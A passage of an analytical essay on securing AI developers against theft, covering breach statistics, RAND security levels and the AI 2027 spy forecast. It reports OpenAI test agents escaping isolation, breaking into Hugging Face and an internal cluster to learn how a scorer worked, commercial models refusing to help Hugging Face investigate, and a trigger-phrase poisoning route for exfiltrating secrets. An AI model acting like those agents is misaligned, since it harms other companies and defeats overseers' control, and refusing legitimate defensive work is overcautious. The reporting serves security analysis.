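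These records also cover only attackers who used Anthropic's own service, where its staff could see them. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines leaves no such records. AISI found that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber skills, so a careful state would lose little capability by using an open model.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the tests and meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet, but they escaped.

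OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigate what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

The agents moved through several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend and collected credentials that gave them further access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that they had reached a limited set of internal datasets and that the company had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. A later company account, which appears in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says the only customer content the agents reached was five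 datasets that seem related to the kind of test they were taking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that some agents copied private test data into a public dataset, so the break-in also caused a small leak.

Many of the agents were working on impossible tasks and looking for a way to pass anyway. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the automated scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. It made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores, according to OpenAI.

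The finding about motive comes from three investigators who spent only six days at OpenAI. They relied on AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and OpenAI defined which events they could examine. But the finding fits the small amount of data the agents took, and nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted anything from Hugging Face.

The break-in is a poor example of spying, since no rival was trying to learn a secret, but it is much better evidence of what a rival could do. Agents got into a real company with real defences, which the simulated networks lack, and no person had to choose the target or approve a step. But Hugging Face's business is to accept files from strangers, which makes it easier to attack than a cluster that holds a leading developer's next model.

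Between 13 and 19 July, the agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. They had started inside the company's systems with very limited permissions, much like an insider. OpenAI says that its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

Like packaging errors, these accidents could increase as research speeds up, because developers will run more agents. But OpenAI found that models can be more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test when they run with the instructions and software that its customers use. Ten times as many agents, each a hundred times less likely to attack, would cause a tenth as many incidents. The number of accidents therefore depends more on whether developers use their existing precautions in their own tests than on the pace of research.

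Hugging Face found and stopped the attack within days, whereas OpenAI discovered it after a security alert on 19 July, almost eight weeks after the first signs. A team at OpenAI had seen an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what this meant. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked for the revocation of the credentials the agents had used and heard that they had already been revoked. OpenAI says its monitoring system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in if the system had been running on these tests.

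### AI on the defenders' side

Hugging Face caught the intrusion with the help of AI. Language models sorted through its security alerts and picked out related ones. Other AI agents then analysed a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

The company first tried leading commercial models, but they unexpectedly refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. It had to use GLM-5.2, the open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers instead. Such safeguards slow down attackers who depend on commercial models, but they can also slow down victims.

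Developers have tried to give defenders a head start. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also launched Project Glasswing, a initiative of more than $100 million that gives defenders early access to the model. Its aim, as quoted by Epoch AI, is to "secure the world's most critical software". Early access helps only if defenders fix the flaws they find before attackers have a similar model. Defenders have roughly half a year to do so, based on AISI's estimate of how far open models trail.

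AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which the institute's engineers used leading models to search its own research platform for configuration mistakes, and found and fixed real ones. The UK government has also been trying out such models in its cyber defence, but it warns that a high benchmark score does not necessarily mean that a model will find and fix flaws in practice.

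Mythos Preview got further when AISI let it use more computing power. The writer Drew Breunig, quoted in Willison (2026), concluded from this that to make a system safe, its owner must spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. If he is right, a rich AI developer can protect itself from criminals, but perhaps not from a state that badly wants its secrets.

The rule doesn't account for the fact that a defender who fixes a flaw closes it to every attacker at once, whereas each attacker has to search separately. But it also leaves out that the defender must install the fix. To see how much installation matters, suppose a system has 20 serious flaws and an attacker needs to find only one that is still open.

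| | Attacker's chance of finding any given flaw | Share of flaws the defender has closed | Chance that the attacker finds an open flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10% | 50% | 64% |
| Both sides use AI | 50% | 95% | 40% |
| Both sides use AI, but the defender installs only half of the fixes | 50% | 47.5% | Almost 100% |

When attacker and defender use the same AI, the attacker's chance of success can fall by more than a third or rise to near certainty, depending on how quickly the defender installs fixes. Kokotajlo expected new tools to help both thieves and guards, and left open which would gain more. That depends partly on routine maintenance, which varies widely between companies.

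Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has been separating risky experiments from the internet and from its other systems, so that one break-in does not give access to everything else. It has also tightened access to model weights and uses its own models to test these barriers continuously. When staff receive the most serious kind of alert, they have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says the work has significantly delayed its most advanced research.

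In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had moved some of its technology to offline computers, blocked unapproved outside connections, and limited which employees could learn about sensitive algorithms.

### Large files and short secrets

A limit on outgoing data protects model weights because they take up so much space. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. The table shows how long a thief would need to copy that model, and other things worth stealing, at two possible limits.

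| What the thief copies | Approximate size | Time at 1 megabyte per second | Time at 10 kilobytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a model with a trillion parameters | 1 terabyte | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| Half a million lines of code | 20 megabytes | 20 seconds | 33 minutes |
| Ten pages describing a training method | 30 kilobytes | 0.03 seconds | 3 seconds |

A developer could not run its business on connections slow enough to delay the theft of the ten pages by a day, and an employee could remember the main idea and walk out with it anyway. Restricting who can read the insights, as OpenAI reportedly did, helps more against their theft.

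The limit becomes more useful for protecting weights as research speeds up. Copying that takes 12 days now sets the thief back by 12 days of progress. The same 12 days would set the thief back by four months of progress at today's pace after a tenfold speedup, and by more than three years after a hundredfold speedup. If the leader has replaced the model by then, the thief will have copied an outdated one.

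The protection has limits. A thief willing to accept a slightly worse model can store each parameter in half a byte, which halves the time needed to copy the weights out. A developer also cannot block all outgoing data from computers that answer customers. A cluster that writes ten billion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, has to send out 40 gigabytes daily. The terabyte of weights equals 25 days of that output, so a theft over a few hours should be noticeable, but a slower one might not be.

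Slowing down copying mostly gives people more time to notice it, so its value depends on how long intruders usually stay hidden. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a report by Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, found that half of the intrusions it investigated in 2025 went undetected for 14 days or more. A thief copying at one megabyte per second would finish in 12 days. For espionage the median was 122 days, and a developer would need to limit copying to about 95 kilobytes per second to make it take that long. An alarm that reacts to unusual traffic could detect a theft sooner than these medians suggest, since they come from all kinds of companies.

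### Who is gaining

Breach statistics are the nearest thing to a count of successful attacks, and the latest ones moved slightly in the attackers' favour. The median time before detection in Mandiant's cases rose from 11 days to 14. Mandiant attributes the rise to espionage groups and insiders who aim for long, undetected access, so part of it may reflect a different mix of cases rather than weaker defence.

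Attackers are also using flaws sooner. On average, the first attack now comes seven days before a fix is released, according to a Mandiant estimate cited in Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026). Installing fixes faster does not prevent such attacks. A company has to find the flaw before attackers do, and early access to strong models is meant to help with that.

Companies have become slower to install security fixes. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* reports that the median time to install them grew by 11 days in a year. Verizon (2026) found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, which overtook stolen passwords as the most common way in for the first time in the study's 19 years. Mandiant, which concentrates on targeted attacks, has ranked exploited flaws first for six years, with 32% in 2025.

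Verizon's researchers think that slow fixing explains more of this change than AI does, although they expect AI to make it worse, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). The dates support their view, because the breaches happened between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), and Mythos Preview did not come out until April 2026. If both studies keep to their usual periods, their first editions to cover a full year with such models available will appear in 2028.

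A share of breaches also doesn't measure their number. The share involving exploited flaws could have risen to 31% because there were more such breaches or because thieves stole fewer passwords. Neither study counts attempts, so nobody can calculate from them how the success rate has changed. They do rule out a large gain for defenders by the end of 2025, since each of these measures would then have moved the other way.

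The 122 days matter more for Kokotajlo's argument than the small changes from year to year. He thought a lead of 0.3 years, or about 110 days, was enough at a hundredfold speedup. More than half of the espionage intrusions in Mandiant's sample lasted longer than that. An intruder already inside the leader's network could therefore stay for the whole race and read each discovery as the leader made it, without breaking in again. Even at a tenfold speedup, 122 days would contain more than three years of discoveries at today's pace.

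A project can also lose secrets through companies it works with. ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) reports that the share of breaches involving an outside company doubled, from 15% in Verizon's previous edition to 30%. Meta and Mistral both had model weights leak after giving them to outsiders, so protecting a developer's secrets depends on more than its own defences.

### What still takes people and factories

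All of this evidence concerns breaking into networks and taking data out. In the campaign that Anthropic reported, AI also sorted the stolen files by their value to an intelligence service, which is a first step towards understanding them. Nobody has published a measurement of how fast a rival can turn stolen AI research into a working system, with or without AI. Intrusion tests also don't show how soon a rival that lacks chips can get enough of them.

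There is also little in the data about recruited spies. People played a part in about 60% of the breaches in Verizon's 2025 edition, roughly the same as the year before, but this figure includes everyone who opened a harmful attachment or fell for a false request, few of whom meant to betray their employer. Mandiant's figure of 122 days also applies to its cases of North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false names. These workers are closer to the spy Kokotajlo had in mind, who must be hired and then trusted before seeing anything important.

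Deceiving an employee is much quicker than recruiting one, and AI could plausibly speed it up. In the attacks Mandiant investigated, the second most common way in was persuading someone to give access, often by telephone. Software that can hold a convincing conversation could make thousands of such calls at once. The slow human steps that Kokotajlo relied on therefore protect a project from spies who must build a career inside it, but they don't stop a caller from tricking an employee into giving up a password.

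## Expert ratings and forecasts

Breach statistics contain little about recruited spies, and intelligence services rarely publish what they know. Researchers at RAND therefore asked security and intelligence specialists which attacks on an AI developer would work. Their answers indicate how exposed developers are today, but not how many secrets they lose each year. The security forecast that accompanies the AI 2027 scenario is the fullest source for numbers of that kind.

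### Attackers and security levels

RAND (2024) examined how attackers could steal model weights. It listed 38 routes of attack, most of which attackers have already used somewhere, and interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the method to the theft of algorithmic insights. Both reports sort attackers by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and define five security levels, each of which should stop the attackers in the same row of the table.

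| Level | Attackers | People | Time | Budget | Example of what protecting insights requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | 1 | Several days | $1,000 | Software that detects intruders |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | 10 | Several months | $1 million | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff, no personal devices |
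| 4 | Standard operations by leading states | 100 | A year | $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, limits on travel |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | Isolated buildings, no remote work, perhaps living on site |

Insiders have little money, but they are in the third row because stopping them costs about as much as stopping a criminal syndicate. RAND makes a weaker claim for the top level than for the others, saying only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. In 2024, RAND considered this level impossible to achieve for model weights.

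The time column gives Kokotajlo's claim some support. If AI research sped up tenfold, the leader would make ten years of progress at today's pace during a standard state operation that takes a year. But the scale describes teams of people. If AI did nine tenths of the work in an operation that now takes a hundred people a year, the same team could finish in about five weeks, or ten people could finish in a year. A criminal group could then attempt operations that only states can manage today, though it would still lack a state's legal cover and access to communication networks.

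According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the buildings, staff vetting and separate suppliers needed for level 5 security can take years to arrange. Kokotajlo expected institutions to stay much the same during a speedup, which would slow the leader's defences as well as its rivals' spies. If a secure site takes two years to build and research runs ten times faster, the leader will make as much progress before moving in as it would in twenty years at today's pace.

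### Routes through people

In the 2024 study, experts scored attack routes from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) for each class of attacker. The score was the chance that one operation could carry out the attack against an average technology company with level 1 protection. An attack counted as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and RAND used a rough centre of opinion instead of calculating an average.

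For the study of insights, 20 experts took part in a workshop in May 2025, ten in San Francisco and ten by filling in worksheets separately. They considered 44 routes, including six new ones. Among the new routes are learning secrets from former employees, drawing them out of current employees in conversation, and reading a screen over somebody's shoulder. Any of these three could reveal how a training method works, though none would get a terabyte of weights out of a building.

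The experts answered yes or no to whether each route was feasible and whether defences could reduce the danger. The researchers turned the combined answers into scores from 1 to 5, then compared the scores for attackers and defences. Where the gap was large, they tightened or loosened the proposed security level.

The experts rated exploiting people and careless procedures as highly feasible for attackers of every strength. Even an amateur with $1,000 and a few days could trick an employee, find an exposed password or get information from a former employee. Workshop participants consistently treated human spying as the most urgent threat.

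These ratings suggest that developers' security is weak today, but they are compatible with Kokotajlo's forecast of a small rise, because most of the routes depend on meetings, friendships and job changes, and faster research does little to increase these.

Two of the routes involve AI, and a company that runs more AI agents creates more opportunities for both. A coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may reveal parts of it to an employee who isn't allowed to see them. An attacker might poison a model's training data so that the model copies secrets to a less protected place when it encounters a certain phrase or date.

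The ratings are weaker evidence than their 1-to-5 scale suggests. The scores are built from yes-or-no answers, so they mainly measure how many experts think a route is possible. A route that everyone considers barely feasible could therefore score higher than one that usually works but that some experts doubt. If the experts pictured an average company with basic protection, as in 2024, their answers exaggerate the danger to a well-guarded developer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but the appendix has no scores, so outsiders cannot check how far the human routes stood out from the others.

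The choice of experts may also have influenced the result. Only one of the 20 was an AI researcher, while three specialised in human spying. Specialists may know about attacks that others don't, or they may overrate the threats they work on. The 2024 study may also have a commercial bias. One of its authors, Dan Lahav, is chief executive of the AI security company Irregular, according to the company's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Such companies benefit when developers worry about theft.

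Experts agreed most about weak attackers and least about strong states. In the 2024 interviews, some thought level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2025, specialists from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms were worth their cost, but most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential against states. The disagreement may come partly from differences in what the experts are allowed to know, because many national security experts had told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of the leading states' attacks.

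### Making each leak smaller

The experts agreed strongly that a developer must divide its secrets into compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a hypothetical lab whose training recipe saves a lot of computing power. A researcher on another team needs to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of data.

If the laboratory has no compartments, a colleague shares the whole recipe with a researcher by pasting it into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the leader of the recipe team sends the researcher a summary instead. At level 3, someone prepares a summary that leaves out the techniques, and software records the transfer. At level 5, the researcher doesn't know who works on the recipe, and two people carry the summary between buildings under guard.

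A spy who recruited this researcher would get the whole recipe in the first case and almost nothing useful in the last. A leader could therefore lose far less information even if the number of spies stayed the same. Suppose a company divides its secrets equally among ten compartments and each employee can see only one. A spy then gets at most a tenth of the secrets, and a rival needs at least ten spies to learn them all.

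Compartments also slow research, since AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Workshop experts who wanted more protection did not deny this drawback, and those who stressed it did not generally deny that the protection was necessary. The strictest rules will keep more of a leading project's discoveries secret, but the project may make fewer discoveries under them.

### A forecast with spies in it

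Romeo Dean wrote the security forecast for AI 2027, published in April 2025. It follows a leading American company, "OpenBrain", and a leading Chinese one, "DeepCent", until December 2027. Dean kept RAND's five classes of attacker but made the levels more precise.

A developer's weights are at a given level if the developer has a 95% chance of stopping the matching attackers from stealing its best model in under two months. For secrets, Dean imagines ranking everything the developer learned in the past month by usefulness and keeping the top 10 kilobytes, which is a few pages of text. The developer must have a 95% chance of losing no more than one kilobyte of this, so losing one page of notes can be enough for a breach.

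Dean writes that stealing secrets requires about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, comparing one kilobyte with two terabytes a month. The correct ratio is about two billion, which strengthens his argument because limits on outgoing data are even less useful for protecting secrets than he implied.

He also estimates how many employees have access to more than a tenth of the month's most important information, and how many of them leak it to the other side, willingly or under pressure. He starts by assuming that 0.5% are leaking, based on the share of spies among the thousand most important people in the Manhattan Project, and raises this to 1% as governments take more interest in AI. The first four columns below are his figures for OpenBrain. The last two are a rough calculation that assumes each leaker sees a random tenth of the most important information, which is about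 the minimum to count under his definition.

| Date | How many times faster AI makes research | Staff with access | Leakers among them | Share of best secrets that escape | Progress that escapes each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1.05 | 1,000 | 5 | 41% | 0.4 months' worth |
| December 2025 | 1.3 | 1,500 | 10 | 65% | 0.8 months' worth |
| December 2026 | 2 | 2,000 | 20 | 88% | 1.8 months' worth |
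| April 2027 | 5 | 300 | 3 | 27% | 1.4 months' worth |
| August 2027 | 25 | 200 | 1 | 10% | 2.5 months' worth |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 0% | None |

"Months' worth" means months of progress without help from AI. The calculation leaves out hacking, conversations and stolen weights.

Until the end of 2026, Dean's numbers contradict Kokotajlo's claim. The number of leakers quadruples while the speed of research roughly doubles, so there are about twice as many leakers per unit of progress. Half of the increase comes from a larger staff and half from a larger share of staff leaking, and neither depends much on the pace of research.

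The forecast trend reverses sharply in 2027, when AI takes over much of the research and the company can therefore exclude most of its staff from the secrets. Between December 2026 and August 2027, the number of leakers falls from 20 to one while research becomes 12.5 times faster, so there are 250 times fewer leakers per unit of progress. Kokotajlo has since made the same argument about spies, who would have nobody left to recruit. But he also led the AI 2027 project, so its forecast is not independent support for his view.

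By this calculation, the one spy left in August 2027 passes on more progress each month than all 20 did in December 2026, because a month of research produces much more progress by then. This hardly helps the rival keep up, since the leader still keeps 22.5 months' worth of progress to itself every month, compared with about a week's worth in December 2026.

The forecast also depends heavily on the last spy losing access, which Dean expects to happen when the staff shrinks from 200 to 100. In December 2027, when research runs a thousand times faster, one remaining spy with access to a tenth of the secrets could pass on more than eight years' worth of progress a month. The rival would still miss nine tenths of the leader's secrets, but it would learn far more than it could have from 20 spies a year earlier.

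The starting share of 0.5% is uncertain. Each year there is about one known American spy per million people with access to classified information. Even if each went on spying for ten years, only about 0.001% would be active at any time, one five-hundredth of the share Dean assumes. He has reason to assume a higher share, because the American figure omits undetected spies and includes many people whose secrets no foreign state would try hard to get. But a small change in who counts as an important target can greatly change the estimate.

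### What the polls add

Dean drew on two polls from AI security workshops. At the first, in Berkeley in November 2024, 21 of the 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal the weights of a leading American model before 2030, and two disagreed. Seventeen thought that no company would reach level 5 for its weights without legal pressure and government help. Fifteen disagreed that a government could get a whole AI project to level 5 in under six months, even with more than $100 billion.

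Ten people took part in the second poll, in January 2025. On average they gave a 51% chance that a group of 200 top researchers in an American government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the government had selected the group to avoid this. For a Chinese project they gave 32%.

These answers provide a check on Dean's numbers. If every researcher carries the same independent risk, a 51% chance of a spy in a group of 200 implies a risk of about 0.36% per person, somewhat below Dean's 0.5%. At that risk, a group of 100 would have a 30% chance of including a spy. On the poll's odds, the most likely outcome in December 2027 is that there are no spies, though it would not be safe to assume so.

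Both polls are small, and people who choose to attend a workshop on AI security probably worry about theft more than most. With ten answers, one participant moving from 50% to 100% would raise the average by five points. The first poll's near-consensus on weight theft depends less on any one person's answer, but it doesn't show how theft would change with the pace of research. Its deadline is also more than five years after the poll, and a single theft by then could make the prediction correct.

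### Would a state steal the weights only once?

In Dean's forecast, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2, in early 2027. The American government discovers the theft within a month and helps the company improve its security, which reaches level 5 in December. The people Dean polled gave a 47% chance that the government would learn of such a theft within a month, and a 42% chance that a very large computing cluster would reach level 5 before 2028. He raised both estimates because the scenario assumes faster AI progress and more government involvement.

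After the scenario came out, a critic in an online discussion called it naive to think China could steal weights only once or twice. The critic argued that China would already have insiders at the company who knew how its systems worked, and that it could also distil the American models.

One of the scenario's authors replied that a theft of Agent-3 or Agent-4 was also very plausible and that the choice had been close. The authors settled on one theft because OpenBrain and the government could quickly make a second much harder and slower. China was also only two to three months behind by then, so it had less to gain from another theft, given the cost and preparation time.

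A researcher who had commented on a draft added that a fast takeoff leaves time for only a few operations that take months. The leader in the scenario has just three main models before December 2027, so two thefts in a year would give a rival two thirds of them, even though the rate sounds low.

The scenario's main obstacle to a second theft is a limit on outgoing data. OpenBrain closes enough fast connections that copying Agent-3's ten-terabyte file would take more than three months. Research runs five times faster in April 2027, so three months would bring 15 months' worth of progress. At August's speed, three months would bring more than six years' worth.

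But the same researcher had become less confident in such limits, partly because developers seemed to be moving towards smaller models with more training by trial and error. A thief who could copy ten terabytes in three months could copy a one-terabyte model in nine days. He now guessed that China would probably have stolen a full set of weights again, though a single theft remained plausible.

He also objected that the security forecast leaves out distillation. A rival with its own good base model could distil the skills that the leader added late in training, and the limit on outgoing data would hardly slow this down. The 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used for its smaller reasoning models would fill roughly 16 gigabytes, which would take about three and a half hours to send out at the scenario's rate.

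He thought including distillation would make only a moderate difference to the forecast. It is unclear how much of a future model's value will come from those later stages. A company that can protect a few kilobytes of secrets from a state should also be able to stop large-scale copying of its model's answers, and Dean expects OpenBrain to manage this by the end of 2027. That still leaves China most of the year to copy this way, if it had access to the model's answers.

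The critics have the stronger argument, since both defenders accepted that further thefts were plausible or even probable. The forecast describes one coherent scenario, so including only one theft does not imply that a second is unlikely.

### The predictions so far

Some of Dean's predictions for 2026 can already be compared with events.

| Prediction in AI 2027 | Evidence by autumn 2026 | Result |
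|---|---|---|
| AI makes research twice as fast by December 2026 | METR estimates that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled, mostly because of AI | Close |
| China stays about six months behind until early 2027 | Epoch AI and CAISI find lags of about four to seven months | Close |
| By December 2026, AI can do half of the hacking tasks that take five experts five hours | Claude Mythos Preview finished a simulated 20-hour attack in 6 of 10 attempts in May | Perhaps early |
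| China merges its AI companies into one national project around mid-2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still release their own models | Apparently wrong |
| American companies change office and staff security little through 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted access to sensitive work | Partly wrong |
| OpenBrain has 2,000 staff with access, 20 of them leaking | No developer has published comparable figures | Unknown |

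The comparison of hacking skills is rough. Five experts working for five hours do 25 hours of work, a little more than AISI's estimate for the simulated attack, but nobody defended the simulated network. METR's estimate is also uncertain and covers a single company.

Dean did best at forecasting AI capabilities and the gap between countries, where he could extend existing trends. He did worse at forecasting what governments and companies would do. His numbers for spies depend mostly on what governments and companies do, so his success at extending trends is little reason to trust those numbers.

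He expected the Chinese merger to create a national project with its staff and computers in one guarded zone, which would help China protect itself. That merger has not happened, so each company would have to protect itself. If the state stole an American model, it would also have to choose which companies should get it, and each extra recipient would make the theft harder to hide.

The central prediction, a theft of weights in early 2027, will be hard to check. Even if American officials discovered the theft within a month, they might keep it secret, as OpenAI did for more than a year with the 2023 intrusion. If no theft has been announced by the summer of 2027, that will be only weak evidence that none happened.
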